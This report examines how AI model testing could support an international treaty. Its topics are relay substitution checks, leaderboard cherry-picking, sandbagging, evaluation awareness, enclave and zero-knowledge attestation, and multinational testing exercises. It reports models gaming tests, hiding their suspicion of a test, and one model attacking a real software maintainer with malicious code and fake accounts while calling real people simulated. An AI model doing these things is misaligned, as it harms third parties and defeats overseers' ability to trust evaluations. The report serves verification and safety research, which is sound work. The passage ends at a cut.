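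It has become cheap to check whether an AI service is running the model it claims to run. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asks a service to make simple choices, such as picking a random number from a list. Models favour different answers, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. Across all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, the test had a high detection rate with 250 requests, which cost less than five US cents. The researchers set it to wrongly accuse an honest service about 5% of the time.

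These tests work much less well against a seller who expects them. A reseller that recognised all 250 questions could send them to the genuine model and all other requests to the cheap one. The test would flag this reseller about 5% of the time, as often as it flags an honest one, and asking more questions of the same kind would not help. The seller may not even need to recognise the questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined a service that answered one request in five with a compressed model, using the same type of test as Gao and colleagues. The test did no better than chance. The paper concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider, and suggested secure hardware as a possible remedy.

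*AgentProv* (2026) reports that comparing texts can lead an auditor to wrongly accuse an honest provider that runs the right model but adds its own instructions to each request. It proposes comparing the tools a model chooses when it acts as an agent instead of texts. This method detected that one model had been substituted for the other in all 630 pairs tested.

### The best of 27

Meta had also tested other models on the same leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there in a single month before it released Llama 4. The site let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

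Luck alone can make such a practice worthwhile. Suppose 27 versions are all equally good, with a true rating of 1300, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one version scores less than *x* standard deviations above its true level, the chance that all 27 do is

Φ(*x*)²⁷.

This equals 50% when Φ(*x*) is about 0.975, so the best score has a 50% chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high. On average it is 2.0 standard deviations too high, so the developer would publish a rating of about 1320 for a model no better than the other 26. The best of ten would be 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 100 would be 2.5 too high, so most of the benefit comes from the first few entries.

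Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer entered. A single model has only a 2.3% chance of scoring two or more standard deviations above its true level, but if the developer enters 27 versions, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

Real versions also differ in quality, and picking the best one is ordinary product development. Singh and colleagues estimate that ten private versions can add about 100 points to a published rating, and part of such a gain may reflect better quality. A tester can separate quality from luck by running the chosen version again on fresh prompts. In the example, its expected score would fall back to 1300. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently and limit how many versions each developer can test.

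If a treaty banned models above some level of ability, developers would want low scores instead of high ones. A developer could publish the worst of 27 results, which would be about two standard deviations too low, or have the model give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Low scores are easier to fake than high ones, because a model that can solve a problem can also fail to solve it. So a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though a high score on a well-guarded test is good evidence that it has one.

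### Volkswagen's software

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

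Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars' emissions in normal driving. In 2013 they put portable instruments in three cars and drove them in Californian cities, in hills and on motorways. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the standard laboratory test.

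Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board then tested updated cars in the laboratory, repeating one part of the usual test cycle, and emissions rose again. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

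### Models that recognise a test

A language model has more clues that it is being tested than Volkswagen's software had. It processes the whole prompt, which in a test may be too tidy, name an invented company, or offer too convenient a temptation to misbehave. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put an agent in a sealed test environment. The agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, according to a summary by AISI.

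*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and answered questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model in the study scored highest. All three companies have since released stronger models.

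Models also bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the rate at which the model voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80%. A tester who only reads what a model writes will miss some cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model suspected a test without writing so.

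A model that can spot a test doesn't necessarily behave worse when it sees none, but there is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models' behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers weakened the internal signals linked to this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was safe, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

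Testers can make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues produced test transcripts that models could not reliably tell from real use. As models improve, keeping tests this realistic will probably take continual work.

### What happened at the UK institute

In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The exercise had a live internet connection and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer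 into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Volkswagen's software lowered the car's emissions when it detected a test. Mythos 5 failed in nearly the opposite way, describing real people in its written reasoning as simulated "personas" and therefore fair targets.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this was by building 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and running eight models through them. It recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else and, when a model refrained, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

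| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
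| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's newer models may have behaved well because Anthropic had trained them better or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. The reasons in the last column slightly favour the training explanation, but a model that suspected a test of its conduct might well give the same reasons.

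The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring either. That model mostly stopped because the attack was difficult, so a more capable model or an easier target might have given a different result.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated. It might have been more careful with real targets, so the 32% figure may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. July's events support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

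### Who is doing the deceiving

At Volkswagen, people wrote the software and lied about it, but an AI model can behave differently under test without anyone having planned it. Developers train models partly on made-up situations in which good behaviour earns a reward. If those situations resemble the tests, the model may learn to behave well only in such situations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, and this awareness may account for some of the apparent improvement.

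When only the model is trying to deceive, the developer is also a target and has good reason to help the tester. The developer can hand over the model's full reasoning, records of real use and access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic and the UK institute shared the unredacted transcripts of the July runs with small teams on both sides. The institute could hardly have analysed the incident without the model's reasoning.

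A dishonest developer could withhold or falsify all of that. It could substitute another model, hide bad results or choose easy test cases, none of which a model normally controls. It could also train the model to behave well, or to seem weak, whenever the prompt looks like a test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise emissions tests. Security researchers later found Volkswagen's switch in the engine computers' code, but in a neural network the same behaviour would be spread over billions of weights rather than written in identifiable lines of code.

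A developer caught this way would also have a better excuse than Volkswagen had, because it could claim, perhaps truthfully, that the model had learned the behavior by itself during training. If a treaty defined a breach partly by intent, a verifier would probably need e-mails or a witness to prove one. A rule that held the developer responsible for any large difference between the model's behavior in tests and in use would be much easier to apply, although it would sometimes punish an honest mistake.

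A false result can also have both causes at once. A developer might notice that its model recognises tests and decide not to investigate, because the scores are good. No one has programmed the model to deceive the test, but the company is presenting a result it has reason to doubt.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

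*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003,

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of prompts. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that answers ten million prompts.

The bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose the tester used short questions, but 5% of real use consists of long conversations in which the chatbot fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, well above the bound, and testing a million more short questions would not reveal these failures. Inspectors who visit only declared data halls have the same problem with an undeclared one. Someone attacking the chatbot searches for a prompt that works instead of drawing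 prompts at random, and can then reuse it.

The UK institute's investigation includes a clear case of test questions that did not match the job. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point in the July run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. To the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

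With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A tester who used only direct questions would have given Mythos 5 a good report that was accurate about its answers, but would have learned very little about how the model behaves several hours into a difficult task.

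A model can also score well because it was trained on prompts like those in the test. A developer that enters many models on LMArena receives many of the prompts visitors type there, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A customer with different questions might notice little improvement. Practising on real questions is a sensible way to train a chatbot, so the developer has not necessarily cheated, but the score no longer measures general quality.

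### Don't other regulators face cheats too?

Manufacturers of cars, medicines and food have all cheated on tests, but people don't treat this as a reason to stop testing them. Regulated products are generally safer than they would otherwise be. Dismissing AI testing because some companies will try to cheat would be unreasonable.

But a car regulator can check more than the test that the manufacturer chose to run. The EPA can test cars that customers already own, so the manufacturer cannot hand-pick every sample. The agency can also demand records, change the test procedure without warning, and refuse to let a new model go on sale. The threat of such a refusal finally made Volkswagen confess. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay US authorities $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of what it paid to buy back or repair cars. Two of its employees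 went to prison in the United States.

Voluntary testing gives the tester almost none of this. A company that uses AI Verify can choose the version, run the test itself, keep the report private and withdraw at any time. If a buyer or a court later finds that the report was misleading, ordinary fraud and contract law may apply, but the AI Verify Foundation has no power to inspect the company on site.

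Legal powers do not guarantee that tests will catch deception either. Volkswagen's cheating software went undetected for about six years even though the tests were compulsory, and US regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. The first strong evidence against Volkswagen came from outsiders who could obtain the cars and drive them. Researchers can similarly test a public chatbot by buying access as customers under another name, but they cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally.

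A treaty verifier would be in a weaker position than the EPA. Volkswagen had to hide its software from the government, whereas a state that breaks a treaty controls the police, the courts and perhaps the laboratory. The verifier would have only the powers the state had agreed to give it. It would need a way to check each of the four premises before a test score could count as evidence of compliance.

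## Which testing tools could serve treaty verification

How much a treaty verifier can borrow from product testing depends on what the treaty forbids. Some rules concern a model's behaviour, which testers already know how to measure. Others concern events that leave no trace in the model's answers. The following five clauses are hypothetical, but a treaty on training and deployment might well contain something like each of them:

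1. No party trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. No party releases a model before it has passed an agreed test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
3. Every released model keeps refusing a listed set of requests.
4. Each party reports every serious AI incident within three days.
5. No developer uses a model above an agreed threshold for its own work.

### What a toolkit can show about each clause

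Testing tools are nearly useless for verifying the training limit, because two models can give the same answers after very different amounts of computation. If a model that its developer declared at 10²⁴ FLOP matched rivals trained with a hundred times as much, other governments would want to know how. But the developer might have found a better method or trained on a stronger model's answers, and a developer that was cheating could make its model underperform on the tests, so the evidence has to come from the chips. Testing becomes useful only after somebody has connected the training run to a particular model. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verifier could rerun parts of the training and compare the fingerprint of the resulting weights with the fingerprint of the model in use.

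The pre-release test is much closer to ordinary assurance testing, and a toolkit can supply the questions, software and scoring. But the toolkit can't show that the tested model is the one on sale, or that a low score reflects a real inability. The treaty would have to address both problems, as well as changes to the model. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often alter a model between outside testing and launch. If every alteration required a new test, developers couldn't fix faults quickly, but if none did, the results would soon apply to a model that nobody uses. A tamper-proof record of versions could show that the released model is a slightly changed copy of the tested one, though negotiators would still have to decide how much change to allow without a new test.

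They would also have to choose the pass mark. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier might prove beyond doubt that a model scored below a limit, even though nobody has shown that models below the limit are safe.

The refusal rule suits outside testers best, since anyone can buy access to a released model and send it the listed requests. A single harmful answer proves the safeguard failed, so the clause needs a tolerated failure rate. Without one, every party will probably be in breach on the day the clause takes effect. Safeguards often sit outside the model, in filters or standing instructions, so the verifier has to identify the whole service as well as the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, users can train the refusals away on their own machines, so the clause would have to ban publication or exempt those models.

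For incident reports, testers' methods of reading logs and sorting failures into categories would help an investigator decide whether a known event was serious enough to report. Finding events that a developer did not report is much harder. Suppose a developer logged a million agent sessions and failed to report 40 serious incidents among them. An inspector who reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions has about a 33% chance of finding at least one, and would have to read about 72,000 for a 95% chance. An AI model could do most of the reading. But the calculation assumes that the log is complete, and a developer who wants to hide an incident would start by deleting its entry. The clause needs to require developers to keep logs that nobody can alter later, and to give customers, victims and employees a way to report incidents independently.

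For the ban on internal use, testers can measure whether a model is above the threshold if the developer hands it over. They can't discover a model the developer withholds or find out who has been using it. Scher and Thiergart say that to verify rules on use, the verifier must know of every running copy, and every known copy must be under the agreed oversight. Intelligence agencies may be able to infer from economic or military effects that a state is using a far better model than it has declared. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult for AI research and hacking, the uses a rival would probably worry about most. For those uses, a verifier would have to rely on chip records and witnesses.

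### How to make a test credible to a rival

A developer will not hand its weights to a rival government, and a tester should not hand its questions to a developer, who could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. It relies on an enclave, the protected environment that confidential computing creates inside a computer. Adapted to a treaty, the procedure has six steps:

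1. The parties agree on the exact test program and questions, and publish a fingerprint of each.
2. The enclave starts with software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, and both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave calculates a fingerprint of the weights and runs the test.
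5. The chip signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When the developer deploys the model, another enclave fingerprints the weights again and stops if they don't match. It can also sign each answer, so that users know which model produced it.

The final match stops a developer from submitting a mild model for testing and then loading a more dangerous one into the deployment enclave.

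Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The test was slow and expensive because the enclave could not use a graphics chip. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip, and cost about 48 times as much ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12). The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the enclave. At the prototype's speed, an agent would need more than six days to write a million tokens. The researchers expect that an enclave with a graphics chip could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

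The enclave also had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed model on the graphics chip answered 58.9%. Their procedure can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a loss of that size could make a forbidden model score below the limit. When the work appeared, NVIDIA's protected mode ran on only one graphics chip at a time, and a model with 100 billion weights needs at least three H100s.

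Newer systems concentrate on deployment. *KNOX* (2026) presents a design that fingerprints the weights on a protected graphics chip and ties each answer to those weights. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a server checks downloaded weights against fixed fingerprints before it loads the model. Both are useful, but a large commercial service would also need a system for managing the signing keys. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), no such system exists yet for AI.

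The keys are also the scheme's weak point, as they are when chips prove their location. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted keys from current processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Because the attacker needs physical access to the machine, Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the tests, and considers cloud companies natural candidates. That may work between a developer and its customers, but it would be less convincing between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other's cloud companies. A data centre that both governments guard would be better.

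Even a well-guarded test site does not protect the model after deployment, when it runs in the developer's own data centres on chips that the developer can open in private. Inspectors would also have to seal or watch those machines, a far bigger job than guarding one test site.

Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could run the procedure separately on several brands of hardware and rely on whichever they trust. The United States could then trust the results from an American chip, and China those from a Chinese one. But the weights and the questions would be only as secure as the least secure brand.

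A signed result can also mislead without being forged. Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, much as Meta tested 27 private versions on a leaderboard. The proposed remedy is for whoever relies on the result to prescribe the test in advance. A treaty could also require the enclave to log the model's fingerprint before the test begins, so that abandoned attempts are recorded. Imamura's prototype checks Python programs for security flaws, so it provides little evidence about the cost of testing a large language model.

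### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip, because its security rests on mathematics. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score. Committing to the weights before the texts are chosen would also be sensible for a test in an enclave.

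For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, which is less than a page. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds. The auditor could check each proof in under half a second, so even a small country could verify the results for itself. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the times, rather than timing a complete proof.

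At 131 seconds each, proofs for a thousand short texts would take about 36 hours, which is tolerable for a test that a developer runs once before release. Proofs for agents could take far longer. In one recent hacking exercise, a single attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, nearly 5,000 times as many as in each of these proofs.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) puts the overhead of a full proof at a thousand times or more. It proposes a faster method that checks a few random paths through the network, from the answer back to the input. If the service ran a very different model from the one it promised, the values along those paths should not fit the promised model's weights. The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, and experiments on Llama-2-7B supported it. A verifier could use it for frequent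 spot checks on a deployed model. But it may miss a model that differs only slightly from the promised one, and it reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer might refuse to show a rival.

A proof based on either enclaves or mathematics covers only the model the developer submitted. A second, undeclared model could be running in another building. The submitted model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or behave differently in use because the developer has given it new tools or instructions. None of these changes the fingerprint of the submitted model's weights.

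A proof also cannot improve a poor test. Scher and Thiergart regard making evaluations secure as a mostly narrow technical problem, and making them effective as a long scientific one. To find out what a model can do, testers may need to train it further or examine its internal activity. Such open-ended work is awkward in an enclave that runs only pre-approved code. Inspectors would have more freedom in a data centre that both sides trust. More simply, inspectors could watch the developer run the evaluation. This could begin without new hardware, but they might struggle to confirm that the developer was testing the right model.

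### What the joint exercises found

A treaty test would also have to give similar results whoever ran it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has examined how much results depend on the tester's choices. UK AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

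The network has run at least three joint exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore's institute led the February exercise, which examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. It also led the part of the third exercise on fraud and data leaks by agents, and ran both sets of tests on the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot toolkit.

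*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the language exercise, in which the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to defeat the safeguards. On average, people judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English.

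An AI judge also graded the answers. Its verdicts differed from those of the human reviewers most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the judge often missed.

The Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, did not work in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016. A treaty's list of forbidden requests would have the same problem wherever national laws differ, so it should probably include only requests that are dangerous everywhere.

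*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated exercise on agents, in which the institutes gave two models tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools such as e-mail and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but involved a file with hidden instructions to steal data, or a password that the agent ought to leave out of a public post. Average pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, much lower than in the language exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

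Those percentages depend heavily on how the testers graded. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused, and could also fail by using a tool incorrectly. In the English tests, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such execution failures. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. A combined score may be acceptable for a company choosing a product, but a treaty that forbids dangerous agents needs a separate score for danger.

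The choice of judge mattered even more than in the language exercise. Across the nine languages, one AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. If every disagreement favoured the agent, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 61% at 15% disagreement and 87% at 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. If AI judges were also stricter in Mandarin in a treaty test, China could reasonably complain that the method was biased.

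The exercise also tested each model on only 156 tasks per language, once each. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a 95% interval of about 38% to 54%, so the exercise could not distinguish models or languages whose pass rates differed by only a few points. Seah and colleagues recognised this and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

The UK institute led the hacking part of the third exercise, which tried to measure directly how the testing method affects results. The testers ran two open models, which they called E and F, on puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, and then changed one setting at a time.

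| What the testers changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The largest effect, with both models doing much worse on Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random the answers are | High values hurt Model E but not Model F |
| Extra instructions to reason carefully | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no gain for Model E on Cybench |

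These results are fairly encouraging for a treaty because they suggest that negotiators might mostly have to agree on the tasks, rather than on every setting. But the exercise covered only two models, and a stronger model might make better use of a larger token limit.

A treaty also needs a rule for the number of attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some but not all of its ten attempts, and Model E did the same with 39. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five has an 80% chance of failing a single attempt, but only an 11% chance of failing all ten. For a clause on dangerous capabilities, it seems right to count a single success in ten attempts, because a real attacker can try again. The average success rate would be more informative for a clause on reliable safeguards.

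In June 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with a joint study of agents that leak data during routine work, with no attacker involved. The network has also begun to write guidance. A meeting in San Diego in December 2025 led to a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, and NAAIMES published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July. NIST added that its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. China would probably want to help write any method that a treaty imposed on it.

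In both exercises, the network concealed which model received which score. That was reasonable because the institutes wanted to improve their methods, not rank companies. A treaty verifier would instead have to tie every score to one identifiable model.

### Judging the toolkit part by part

Most parts of an assurance toolkit would be useful to a verifier under some condition, and the condition usually concerns who controls the part.

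| Part | Condition for using it under a treaty | Value if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Test specifications | The parties fix the tasks, settings, attempts, judge and pass mark in advance | High |
| Open-source test software | A party without a stake in the result runs a fingerprinted copy on the right model | High |
| Statistical methods | The verifier draws the sample, and from a complete list | High |
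| Red-teaming | The testers choose their own attacks and have enough access and time | High for finding dangers, low for ruling them out |
| Log analysis | The operator cannot delete or rewrite entries | Moderate |
| Process checks | Inspectors can question staff and compare documents with outside records | Low to moderate |
| Report formats | Reports include the model's fingerprint, the settings and every failed run | Moderate |
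| Incident categories | The definitions are precise, and someone besides the developer can report | Moderate |

A treaty specification has to settle choices that a specification written for a company can leave open, because a party that can choose the judge or the number of attempts can often choose the result. Singapore's starter kits, for example, can leave thresholds open because the company knows its own product. Negotiators might borrow vocabulary and procedures from an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. They should cite a dated edition, so that a later revision doesn't change a party's obligations without its consent. They would also need rules for proving which model the testers examined, which a commercial tester can often establish by asking the client.

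Open-source software is especially useful between rivals because each can check the code for hidden tricks. The institutes put the prompts from the language exercise in Moonshot's public repository, which lets other researchers repeat the test but also lets a developer train on the prompts. A treaty should require the software to be public and the questions to stay secret until after the test. Releasing the questions afterwards would let the developer challenge unfair ones, though testers would then need a new set each time.

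Statistical methods need the least adaptation. The UK institute's HiBayES, a framework used in the hacking exercise, estimates how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the benchmark or the settings. It would work equally well on a rival's model, but its estimates would mean little if the rival had chosen which runs to include.

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is especially valuable for clauses on refusals and dangerous capabilities, because a successful attack is hard to dismiss. The best red teams want deep access to the model, which a state may fear would enable spying. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals might one day jointly build an AI tester that examines the model without leaking sensitive information. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it, so human testers in a guarded building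 seem more realistic for now.

Of the available tools, test software that the owner runs and documents that the owner supplies provide the weakest evidence. An owner who runs the software controls the model, the computer and the report, so the owner can load a different model, repeat the test until the score improves or edit the report. Because the software is open source, the owner can also change the code, and an unsigned report would not show the change. Documents are even easier to produce, since a developer can write a safety policy the week before an inspection.

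A developer's own clean test report is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has released a forbidden model. An honest developer would submit a clean report 99% of the time, and a cheating one would do so 98% of the time because it writes the report itself. After receiving a clean report, the government should still put the chance of a breach at 9.9%. If a neutral party instead runs an authenticated test that an honest developer passes 99% of the time and a cheating one only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a breach to about 2.2%.

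Scher and Thiergart similarly consider self-reported evaluations easy to arrange but worth very little on their own. A treaty should still include them. Inspectors can compare a written report with chip records, logs and employee interviews, and a developer that has put a false score in writing will find it harder to explain the discrepancy as a misunderstanding.

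## Which features of a testing institute could serve treaty verification

An authenticated test by a neutral party is much better evidence than a developer's own report, but a treaty needs someone to run it. Several governments already have institutes that test frontier models, and using one of them would save years of building a new body. Whether an institute could do the job depends on seven features: its legal mandate, right of access, independence from the tested party, funding, staff skills, handling of secrets and authority to report a breach.

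| Feature | Singapore's testing bodies | The IAEA's inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Government designation, with no general law obliging developers to cooperate | The agency's Statute and an agreement with each state |
| Right of access | Whatever a developer agrees to | A treaty right, within negotiated limits |
| Independence | An agency that promotes the industry oversees the work | Staff may not take instructions from any government |
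| Funding | Singapore government grants | Mostly fixed contributions from member states |
| Staff skills | AI testing, especially across languages | Nuclear measurement, accounting and site inspection |
| Handling of secrets | Terms negotiated with each company | Duties of confidentiality under the Statute and the agreements |
| Reporting a breach | No treaty duties to report on | Inspectors report and a board of states decides |

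### A mandate to study

Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to the institute's *About Us* page. The centre does the technical work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also develops the policy and deals with institutes abroad. The National Research Foundation and IMDA fund the centre with a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million), which began in October 2022 and also pays for research outside AI safety.

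The institute's published work fits its task of filling gaps in the science of AI safety. Besides the joint testing exercises, the institute has translated local safety benchmarks with Japan's institute and worked with Canada's to study how consistently AI judges grade answers in different languages. It also examines emotional dependence on AI and the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking. A treaty verifier would need much of the testing research to choose its methods, but none of this work requires the institute to decide whether anyone has broken a commitment.

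Singapore's parliament could give the institute compulsory powers, but they would apply only within Singapore. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that when Anthropic opened its office there in October 2026, it was advertising 12 local jobs, in fields such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. An inspector with a Singaporean warrant could search that office and learn almost nothing about a training run in the United States. To use such powers abroad, the institute would need other states to consent by treaty.

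### Access by memorandum

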